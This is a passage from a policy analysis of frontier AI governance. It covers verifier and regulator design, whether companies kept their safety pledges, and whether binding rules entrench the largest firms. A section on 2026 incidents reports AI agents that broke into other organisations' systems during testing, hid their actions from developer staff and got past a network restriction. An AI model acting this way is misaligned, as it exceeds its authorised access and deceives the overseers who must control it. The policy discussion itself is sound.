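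Letting a regulator update definitions by rule would keep them from going out of date, but rule-making can also be slow. The Commerce Department took 11 months after Biden's order to propose its quarterly reporting rule, and never finished it. Congress would also have to grant the power explicitly, because American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute. A regulator with this power could usually loosen rules as well as tighten them, so new officials could raise a threshold until it covered nobody after a change of government.

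The opposite danger is that officials use a flexible power against companies they dislike, or to favour a few firms. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support more transparency and government expertise but want to avoid any new regulatory apparatus that is likely to be misused. Published criteria and a right of appeal would reduce that risk but make officials somewhat slower to act.

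### Licensed private verifiers

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a larger change in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). A government would set the results it wanted, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Each developer would have to hire one of these regulators and follow its rules. The regulators would compete to find cheaper and better methods, and the government could withdraw the licence of any that failed.

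Private firms that test AI systems can change their tests without waiting for a legislature, and they can pay staff more than a civil service can. The June draft of the Great American AI Act would have had CAISI license such firms, and California has passed its own law on independent verifiers. The idea also appeals to British MPs, who see checking AI systems as a possible export industry.

The main danger is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. Credit-rating agencies had this problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid them to rate mortgage securities, and many of the top ratings proved worthless. The problem could be worse in frontier AI because verifiers would have so few customers. A verifier with five clients of equal size loses a fifth of its revenue if one leaves. The government could assign verifiers to developers, but that would remove much of the competition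 that Hadfield and Clark rely on.

Results are also hard to measure when the harm is rare. A government can compare the private regulators of self-driving cars by crashes per million miles, but it cannot count the engineered pandemics that each verifier of frontier models prevented. It would have to judge the verifiers' methods, which takes the same scarce expertise that the system was supposed to supply. Companies also don't have to follow a verifier's advice unless the law requires it. Under the June draft, they could have ignored their auditors' recommendations.

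### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded evaluators that Amodei proposed in September 2026 could follow training runs as they happened, read internal test results and see how staff used unreleased models. This would do more than any other remedy to narrow the gap between what AI companies know and what regulators know. It would also cover the period before release, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

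Evaluators placed inside AI companies could become too deferential, as some of the bank supervisors Amodei compares them to did. A 2009 review for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, by the finance professor David Beim, found that its supervisors deferred too much to the banks they oversaw. People who spend every day with a company's staff can come to share their assumptions. Rotating evaluators between companies would help, although newcomers would need time to learn each company's systems.

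Evaluators also need someone to whom they can report dangers. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded in its own review that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough. Accenture evaluates Anthropic under a contract with the company. A law could require evaluators to report serious dangers to a regulator, and forbid AI companies from dismissing them or restricting their access for doing so.

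### Paying public experts more

Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", short periods of public service between private jobs. Higher pay would make the tours easier to accept. On Pave's figures, matching market pay for 100 senior specialists might cost $100 million a year in shares alone, as much as Obernolte wants for the whole centre. Paying each of them $400,000 would cost $40 million and might be enough for people who already want to do the work.

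Temporary staff bring recent knowledge of the companies, but they may also hold shares in them or hope to return. A government can require them to sell the shares and to wait after leaving before they work in the industry again. Each condition makes public service less attractive, so the government has to raise the salary further.

Higher pay would probably do the most good in Britain, where AISI already has ministers' support and could use the money to keep experienced staff. At CAISI, recruits would also want to know whether they could publish their findings. Higher pay would not have kept Burns in his post, and it cannot make a developer hand over a model.

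## Whether companies have kept their voluntary commitments

Supporters of voluntary cooperation expect developers to keep their promises without the threat of a fine, while supporters of binding duties expect them to break promises that become expensive to keep. Researchers, journalists and campaigners have been checking since 2023 whether developers have kept their promises, although the companies hold most of the evidence.

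### What the companies promised in Seoul

In May 2024 Britain and South Korea held an AI summit in Seoul, where 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), goes further than the White House commitments of 2023. Each company undertook to:

- assess the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training
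- set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and say what it would do if a model reached one
- not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below the threshold
- explain what part outsiders such as governments play in its assessments, if any
- publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025

Anyone can check whether a framework appeared on time, but usually only a company's own staff know whether it assessed a model during training. The commitments do not settle how much the company should tell others at that stage. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) addresses that question. The promise to stop is even harder to test, because each company chooses its own threshold, and a company whose models never reach it has neither kept nor broken the promise. The commitments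 also let companies change their approach over time if they publish the changes and give reasons.

Four more companies signed later, bringing the total to 20. By November 2025, nine months after the deadline, eight of the 20 had still not published a framework, including all three Chinese signatories, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Publishing a framework was the easiest promise to check.

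### Scores for conduct and for frameworks

The most detailed check on the 2023 commitments is by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats, and applied them to 16 companies. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator, and the whole team settled the quarter on which the two disagreed. The team counted only what the companies themselves had made public by the end of 2024.

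The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%. Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated sound and images | 92% |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% |
| Encouraging outsiders to report flaws | 34% |
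| Protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights. This may be partly because a company that protects its weights well but says nothing about it gets no points. Describing the protections in detail could help a thief. Other scores are too generous. Many companies got full credit for marking AI-generated content because they make no audio or image models. The eight that do averaged 84%. Companies also got credit for a helpful step even if they did something else that worked against it.

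The 53% therefore does not measure the share of promises that companies kept or how much the promises changed their behaviour. All 16 companies published reports on what their models can do, but such reports also help to sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through their agreements with the US AI Safety Institute.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the 12 frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of the field does not fully explain the low scores.

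These scores measure how much a framework promises, and a company could fully comply with a weak one. But Stelling and colleagues found that compliance would often be hard to judge. Most frameworks say that a company "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or will take them "as appropriate", and it is unclear who makes the final decision. All 12 companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. Some had also weakened their frameworks without a clear justification, which seems inconsistent with the promise at Seoul to explain changes.

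For a broader assessment, the *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked seven outside experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and three companies failed. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Four of the nine companies did not answer the institute's survey. Mistral, a French developer that came last, objected that the method penalises open-weight models, whose users can add their own safeguards.

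None of these studies had inside access to the companies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, partly because there is no standard form of external audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes one in which auditors would verify a company's safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Until auditors have that access, outsiders will mostly learn of a broken commitment when a document is missing or something goes wrong.

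### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a report on its safety tests, and within days offered it to all users of its free service. Google published the model card, a document describing how a developer built and tested a model, 22 days after the release, and it contained little about safety. On 28 April Google added details of tests, which had found "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking, according to TIME.

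Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) judged that the omission went back on Google's 2023 promise to publish reports on major new models. In August 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter calling it "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI UK, which campaigns for a pause in frontier development, organised the letter. As Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reports, the signatories wanted Google to:

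- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it
- set a timetable for its safety reports
- name the outside bodies that test each model, with the dates of their tests

In April, Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already run safety tests. In August, it said that it was fulfilling its Seoul commitments and that AISI and other outsiders had tested the model. But it told TIME that it gave AISI the model only after the public release.

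Google can partly defend its conduct under the Seoul commitments, which set no deadline for a report on each model. Companies agreed to consider outside evaluations "as appropriate", including those by their "home governments", meaning the governments of the countries where they have their headquarters. Google's is the United States, so it broke no clear term by giving a British institute the model late. Its silence about the testers is harder to defend, since it had promised to explain what part outsiders played. The April document mentioned outside testers without naming them, and Google did not confirm AISI's role until five months after the release.

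Meta's model card for Llama 4 was about as brief as Google's, and OpenAI published its safety report on Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, 22 days late. xAI released Grok 4 in July and had published no safety report on it by late August. OpenAI declined to write one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". A voluntary promise lets the company decide which models need a report. Under SB 53, a developer that repeated Google's delay with a model above the compute threshold could now face a fine.

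### Anthropic's pledge to pause

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found that the policies it compared provided for halting development and deployment if a company's safeguards could not manage the risks. Anthropic had made such a pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy but dropped it in a new version that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

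There is a serious argument for that condition. If one careful company stops while the others continue, the public gets the same dangerous technology from less careful developers, and the company loses money and influence it could have used to make AI safer. But if four developers are within a few months of one another and all adopt the condition, none has a significant lead, so none has to stop, however dangerous the models become. Stelling and colleagues had already warned that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards.

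The Seoul promise not to develop a model with intolerable risks has no exception for a company whose rivals are close behind. Anthropic published its change, as the Seoul text requires, but the change gave up much of the promise's substance. The Future of Life Institute urged Anthropic to restore the pledge, though it praised the company's commitment to outside audits. The institute's reviewers found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned promises to pause.

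SB 53 does little to prevent this, because a developer can revise its published framework and the legal duty then follows the new text.

### Agents that entered other organisations' systems

The incidents of 2026 concern a different kind of promise, companies' assurances about how carefully they ran their own tests. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that, soon after OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face became public, Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by Claude models. The earliest was in April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The dates below for the Hugging Face attack come from OpenAI's technical report on it.

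| Developer and target | When it happened | How outsiders learned | Did SB 53 require a report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | Anthropic disclosed all three on 30 July | Probably not |
| OpenAI: a German wiki and RubyGems | May | Outside researchers found out before OpenAI disclosed it | Probably not |
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July | Doubtful, but arguable |

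Anthropic disclosed a fourth case in September, and Meta reported an incident of its own. No general federal law required the developers to report these cases, and the scope of the EU's reporting duty is uncertain.

SB 53 was already in force, but most of the incidents it requires developers to report involve death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). None of the break-ins is known to have caused such harm. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). These might include the Hugging Face attack, because the agents had tried to hide their actions from OpenAI's staff.

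When California did act, it used older law. On 16 November its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* nor the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) mentions a claim under SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it ran its tests under strict controls and constant oversight. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable". *Calif. Sues OpenAI Over AI Agents' Attacks During Testing* (Grande, 2026) reports that the complaint alleges at least 80 other incidents involving OpenAI's agents.

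OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major developer had identified, and that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to address it. No court has ruled on the claims. If Bonta wins, the case will support the view that general law can hold a company to its public assurances, though only after harm has occurred.

Officials have had trouble getting information without a lawsuit. Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail", according to Mission Local. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told the outlet that SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024, could have led to compulsory audits and more precautions against loss of control. OpenAI has asked California to amend SB 53 so that developers must monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, which suggests that its existing duties were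 not enough.

### Restraint in 2026

Companies have also done a good deal that no law required. OpenAI let METR investigate the Hugging Face attack and published a technical report on it. But Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that in April 2024, six months after four leading developers agreed to let AISI test models before release, three had yet to do so. AISI has since tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

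Some companies gave up revenue or time:

- In April 2026 Anthropic released Mythos to only a handful of trusted organisations, because the model was so good at finding security flaws, according to The Straits Times' *Global AI industry falls short on safety, think-tank warns*.
- OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer and held back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning until 28 August, as it recounted in *Path to Astra* (2026).
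- Anthropic suspended cybersecurity tests by outside evaluators and some riskier training for several weeks, according to its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
- In September OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

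Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos is the best evidence that companies restrain themselves. Anthropic gave up sales when it made that decision, which came before the summer's scandals and two months after it dropped its pledge to pause. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra was also costly, and the company acted on its own test results. Companies that cared only about growth would probably have released these models.

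The pauses look more like responses to publicity. OpenAI's agents broke into other systems in May, but the company announced a pause only after Hugging Face, a well-known victim, went public. Anthropic disclosed its first three cases two weeks after Hugging Face's announcement, although the earliest dated from April. That delay may have been innocent, since Anthropic may have needed the attack to know what to look for in its own records. Even so, the public learned of the earlier break-ins only because Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems.

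OpenAI's September pause is harder to explain that way. The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traced the pause to an agent that got past a network restriction on 20 September, and OpenAI disclosed this within days. But by then the FTC was investigating the company and a Senate inquiry had begun, so OpenAI had strong reasons to be open. The Associated Press linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents probed American government websites.

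The companies also decide for themselves when to end a pause. OpenAI restarted its largest planned run on 28 August, after adding safeguards, and the agent got past the network restriction 23 days later. Nobody outside the company had to agree that the safeguards were ready, though an outside reviewer might have made the same mistake. David Robinson, who had recently left OpenAI's safety team, said of the White House Accord that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law", according to KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*.

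Some developers want to give part of this judgement to others. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed an industry body to test models before release, according to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed one in July, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers. *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (KTVU, 2026) reports that the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws asked in September for a similar arrangement, in which independent bodies would verify an agreement on the pace of development. The sponsors said this should not replace government action.

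A shared testing body would make it harder for one company to lower its standards unnoticed, but an AI developer could leave a purely voluntary body as soon as it disliked a result. American law requires most stockbrokers to join the authority that Hassabis took as his model, and a government commission oversees that authority.

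## Whether binding rules strengthen or restrain the largest firms

Opponents of binding rules for frontier developers fear that the rules would keep out competitors, because the largest companies could afford to comply and newcomers could not. Supporters reply that legislators can exempt small companies, and that the largest companies are too powerful to operate without an outside check.

### The entrenchment argument

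Much of the cost of complying with a safety law is fixed. However many customers it has, a developer has to study the law, write a safety framework and set up a system for reporting incidents. A large company can spread that cost over more sales, as it does with the cost of training.

Developers may find it harder to find an auditor than to pay one. Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, was the first state law to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers, according to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*. The technology trade group NetChoice objected in its *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) that there were no recognised standards or certified auditors for such audits. If only a few auditors can do the work, they may serve their largest clients first. Amuse on X's opinion piece on the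 federal FRONTIER Act, *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, suggests judging a law by whether a new laboratory could meet its obligations "before its capital runs out".

Large companies also help write the rules. If a company persuades legislators to require something it already does, it spends almost nothing to comply, but a rival may have to spend a good deal. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September 2026 that AI companies were asking for "barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*.

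### Exempting small companies

State frontier laws put their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In New York, a smaller company that trains a model above the compute threshold must still publish a report on it, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. A company that only hosts other developers' models or builds applications on them has no duties under the law. Such a law slightly favours newcomers, since it adds costs for OpenAI that a start-up does not have.

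Supporters also see a firm's size as a reason for oversight, because a fault in a model with a billion users can do more harm than the same fault in a model with a thousand.

The exemptions may become less generous over time. According to Mondaq's article on the Illinois law, only a handful of models exceed 10^26 training operations, but analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. As computing gets cheaper, smaller companies will cross that threshold. The revenue threshold will still spare them the heaviest duties if legislators keep it.

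### What compliance might cost

Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several AI models to read a draft of New York's RAISE Act and estimate how long a frontier developer would need to comply. Their answers ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. AEI's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US* quotes an hourly wage of $100.61 for lawyers. If lawyers did all the work and the highest estimate is right, the first year would cost:

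2,810 hours × $100.61 ≈ $283,000

A duty to accept permanent outside evaluators would cost far more. Anthropic's contract with Accenture is for $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. The table shows both sums as shares of revenue for three hypothetical developers.

| Developer | Annual revenue | $283,000 of legal work | $200 million for evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading laboratory | $50 billion | 0.0006% | 0.4% |
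| Just above the threshold | $500 million | 0.06% | 40% |
| Start-up, if no threshold existed | $2 million | 14% | 100 times revenue |

Even if outside lawyers did all the legal work at $1,000 an hour, it would cost a company with $500 million in revenue less than 0.6% of that revenue, which is too little to hold it back. For the start-up, 14% is a serious burden, although a company that small would need hundreds of millions of dollars from investors to train a frontier model.

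A smaller developer would presumably need fewer evaluators than Anthropic, but the gap between 0.4% and 40% suggests that a law requiring evaluators needs a much higher threshold than a law requiring reports. The FRONTIER Act limits continuing assessment to companies with revenue above $5 billion over three years, or about $1.7 billion a year. Accenture's fee would still be 12% of that annual revenue.

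Rinehart's figures are weak evidence. The AI models disagreed widely, which he took as a sign that the law's cost was hard to predict. He thinks official estimates for such laws tend to be too low. But the draft included outside audits, which New York later dropped.

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), published by The Future Society, a think tank that favoured strict rules, gives a more detailed estimate. It costed the toughest version of the EU's rules then under negotiation, which also covered open-source models. The estimate included five extra staff on San Francisco salaries for at least three months, as well as external tests and documentation. Compliance came to 1.34% of the total investment of about €61 million for a model trained with 10^24 operations, and 0.07% of nearly €2 billion for one trained with 10^26.

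The estimated compliance cost rose only from about €0.8 million to €1.4 million, while the investment grew 33 times. This supports the critics' claim that compliance is mostly a fixed cost, but the cost is small for both models. The result depends partly on the assumption that internal testing takes only a third longer each time training compute grows tenfold. The analysis was also done before anyone had enforced such duties on a frontier developer.

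### Google's gains under the EU's privacy law

The best evidence of how a new law affects competition comes from another industry. The EU began enforcing its data-protection law, the GDPR, on 25 May 2018. Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and these vendors often handle users' data.

For *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites during 2018, using software that made each visit appear to come from France and recorded which vendors the site contacted. A week after enforcement of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began, websites were using 15% fewer vendors. The vendor market's Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of concentration, had risen by 17%, from 146 to 171.

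Websites mostly dropped the smaller vendors. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, concentration fell slightly.

The overall effect had faded by the end of 2018, when the number of vendors and the HHI were roughly back to their earlier levels, although advertising, the category regulators watched most closely, was still 6.3% more concentrated. Regulators did not fine anyone in this industry until the end of 2020, so some websites may have stopped worrying about the law. The study had no clean comparison group, so its later figures are less reliable than those for the first week.

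Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites from 12 months before the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect until six months after. Every vendor lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained market share in advertising and analytics. Even websites that the law did not bind changed their behaviour. There is less good evidence about small companies. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a systematic review, describes one study that relied on 13 interviews and 103 survey responses from German-speaking experts, so it measured their opinions rather than companies' results.

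These studies show that regulation can move business towards the largest companies, but a frontier AI law would probably have a smaller effect. The GDPR applied to small vendors too, while frontier laws exempt most small developers. Websites also dropped vendors to reduce their own legal risk, whereas a business does not break a frontier law by choosing the wrong AI model. A bank might still prefer a developer whose safety reports it can show to its regulator. A similar shift towards the leaders would also matter more in AI than in the vendor market, which had hundreds of competitors and a very low HHI, because fewer AI companies could replace the leaders.

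### What the companies paid for

In 2025 and 2026, the leading AI companies and their backers spent heavily on both sides of the fight over binding rules, mainly through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited money on American federal elections. If binding rules clearly protected the leading companies, all of those companies should want them.

The largest AI political group, Leading the Future, received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. It backs candidates who favour a single national approach to regulating AI. Public First Action, which supports candidates who want more government oversight, raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic. Meta announced $65 million for committees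 concerned with state elections, according to Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both stress that they are independent of the political groups, according to Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026).

The spending had mixed results. An affiliate of Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, and he lost his primary for a seat in Congress. But two committees spent a combined $4.8 million backing a Senate candidate in South Carolina who lost in November, according to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*. By late October the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries and put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general-election races. HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026),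 which relays those figures from The Intercept, links the retreat to public hostility to AI and data centres.

Companies' positions on particular laws are harder to sort into two camps. OpenAI wanted only federal regulation but endorsed Illinois's law, including its audit requirement. It also backed compulsory audits in the FRONTIER Act without endorsing the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The Illinois and federal audits apply to companies of OpenAI's size and not to start-ups, which weakens the objection that audits favour OpenAI because it can afford auditors and others cannot.

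New York's final law is weaker than the earlier draft. The draft that Rinehart read would have fined a developer 5% of a model's computing cost for a first violation, or $5 million if that cost was $100 million, while the final maximum is $1 million. Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* records that the earlier version also had stricter liability rules. Industry pressure may explain some of these changes. If so, companies used their influence to lighten the rules for everyone, including themselves, which does not fit the claim that they want high barriers to entry.

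### How regulators come to serve the industry

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator advances the interests of the industry it oversees instead of the public's. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that capture is more likely where technology changes fast, companies know more than officials and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions exist in frontier AI.

*Both eyes open* (2023) points out that the people qualified to regulate AI often come from AI companies, so regulators and companies may share the same blind spots about risk even without bribery. It also warns that companies may find ways to reward regulators for approving their systems. If being first to market is valuable enough, those rewards could outweigh anything the government offers.

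A company can also influence how officials understand the law. *Regulation and NLP (RegNLP)* (2023) cites a white paper in which OpenAI urged European regulators to interpret the "high-risk" category narrowly for general-purpose systems. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Fifteen described companies influencing which issues politicians discuss, and ten described influence over academic research. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would produce weak rules, no rules or rules with the wrong priorities.

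Groups outside the AI industry could also capture a regulator. Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that AI threatens the incomes of lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies. Those groups could press a central regulator to block useful products. This is a reason to limit a frontier regulator to catastrophic risks, so that it could not decide, for example, whether a chatbot may draft a contract.

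Capture is also possible without binding rules. A testing body that needs a company's permission to see its models has a reason not to offend that company. Giving a regulator a legal right of access removes that reason. The risk of capture therefore matters more to how a regulator is designed than to whether there should be one.

One safeguard is to license several competing verifiers, although developers may choose the most lenient. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes this model, praised the FRONTIER Act for letting the government revoke the licence of a verifier whose work is poor. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, check every year whether there are enough verifiers, whether they are independent and whether new ones can enter the market. Keith reported that Utah legislators are considering how to avoid the conflict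 of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government, non-industry funding for researchers, and more access to policymakers for civil society groups.

### Open-weight developers

The usual duties fit open-weight models badly, because a developer can neither monitor nor recall copies that others have downloaded. Safety testing therefore has to happen before release and cover what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards.

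The state laws of 2025 and 2026 barely affect most of these developers. DeepSeek trained the base model for R1 with about a thirtieth of the laws' threshold of 10^26 operations. A developer that gives its models away may also earn too little to face the heaviest duties. This exemption helps it compete, but it also means those duties would not apply if its model were dangerous. Meta earns too much from advertising to qualify for the exemption.

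It is less clear how the law treats someone who modifies an open-weight model, because California's total includes the compute used for modifications. Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) notes this provision. Suppose a start-up takes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations and spends another 10^22 adapting it. The start-up did less than a ten-thousandth of the computation, but if the law adds the two figures, its version is above the threshold. The start-up might then have to publish its own report, though not the safety framework required of large developers. Legislators could avoid this by counting only the compute that the modifier adds.

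A licensing law could do much more harm to competition. If a regulator approved only models that their developers could monitor and recall, no open-weight model would qualify. Businesses would lose free alternatives that help keep prices down, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would gain. The argument that regulation entrenches the largest firms is strongest for this kind of law, although a government might accept the harm to competition to restrict a model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

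### Whether more rivals make AI safer

Greater competition limits what any one company can do, because customers can leave a developer they distrust and a government can replace a supplier that makes political demands. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argues that developers already have a strong reason to fix their models' behaviour because people will not buy a dangerous product, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. His argument does not cover harm to people other than the buyers.

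More rivals also mean more chances of an accident. Suppose each developer has a 5% chance in a given year of losing control of a dangerous model, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such failure is:

- with 3 developers: 1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14%
- with 10 developers: 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

The real figures could be better or worse. Ten developers sharing the same supply of chips might each build less capable models, which would lower the risk from each. If their models were closer in capability, each developer would have less time for testing before a competitor overtook it, which would raise the risk. The leading laboratories acknowledged this pressure in a July 2026 statement that described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports.

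The effect of competition depends on where it occurs. A new cloud company or application developer weakens the largest firms' hold on customers without necessarily adding another frontier developer, though cheaper computing may speed up the existing ones. Competition between frontier developers carries more risk, which common safety duties would reduce. Competition policy and safety rules therefore work better together than alone.

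### Agreements to slow down

Companies could also ease the race by agreeing to slow down, as Amodei proposed in September. But the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements between rivals that unreasonably restrict trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation. Existing law on research partnerships gives only partial protection.

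How the companies describe an agreement matters under antitrust law. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, a consumer advocacy group, told Clubic that competition economists look first at whether an agreement reduces output, whatever its purpose. He thinks the developers would have been legally safer if they had announced joint work on safety procedures and let later releases follow from that. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, so the law should allow such agreements.

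The legal risk varies with what the companies agree.

| Agreement between developers | Likely risk under competition law |
|---|---|
| Share technical details of attacks and security flaws | Low, because American agencies said in 2014 that such sharing was unlikely to be a problem |
| Use common safety tests, with each company setting its own release dates | Moderate, because strict tests could shut out rivals |
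| Delay releases or limit the pace of training together | High, because the agreement directly reduces what they supply |
| Promise not to exceed the legal minimum on safety | High, because customers lose better products |

The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion after they worked together on technology for reducing emissions and then agreed not to do better than the law required. A joint safety standard can similarly become a maximum as well as a minimum.

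Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain conversations about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* reports that lawmakers and some smaller companies feared an exemption would strengthen the largest firms. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected to "a small group of commercially aligned companies" writing the rules behind a waiver. OpenAI's Chris Lehane said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks and did not need a waiver.

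Officials have suggested smaller steps. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. A company can also ask the department to review a planned collaboration in advance. There is no general guidance, because the Biden administration withdrew the guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024. AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the antitrust agencies asked for comments on a replacement in 2026, and that one research centre proposed a safe harbour for joint research by companies with up to 25% of a market. The safe harbour might not help the leading developers, because their combined share would probably be higher.

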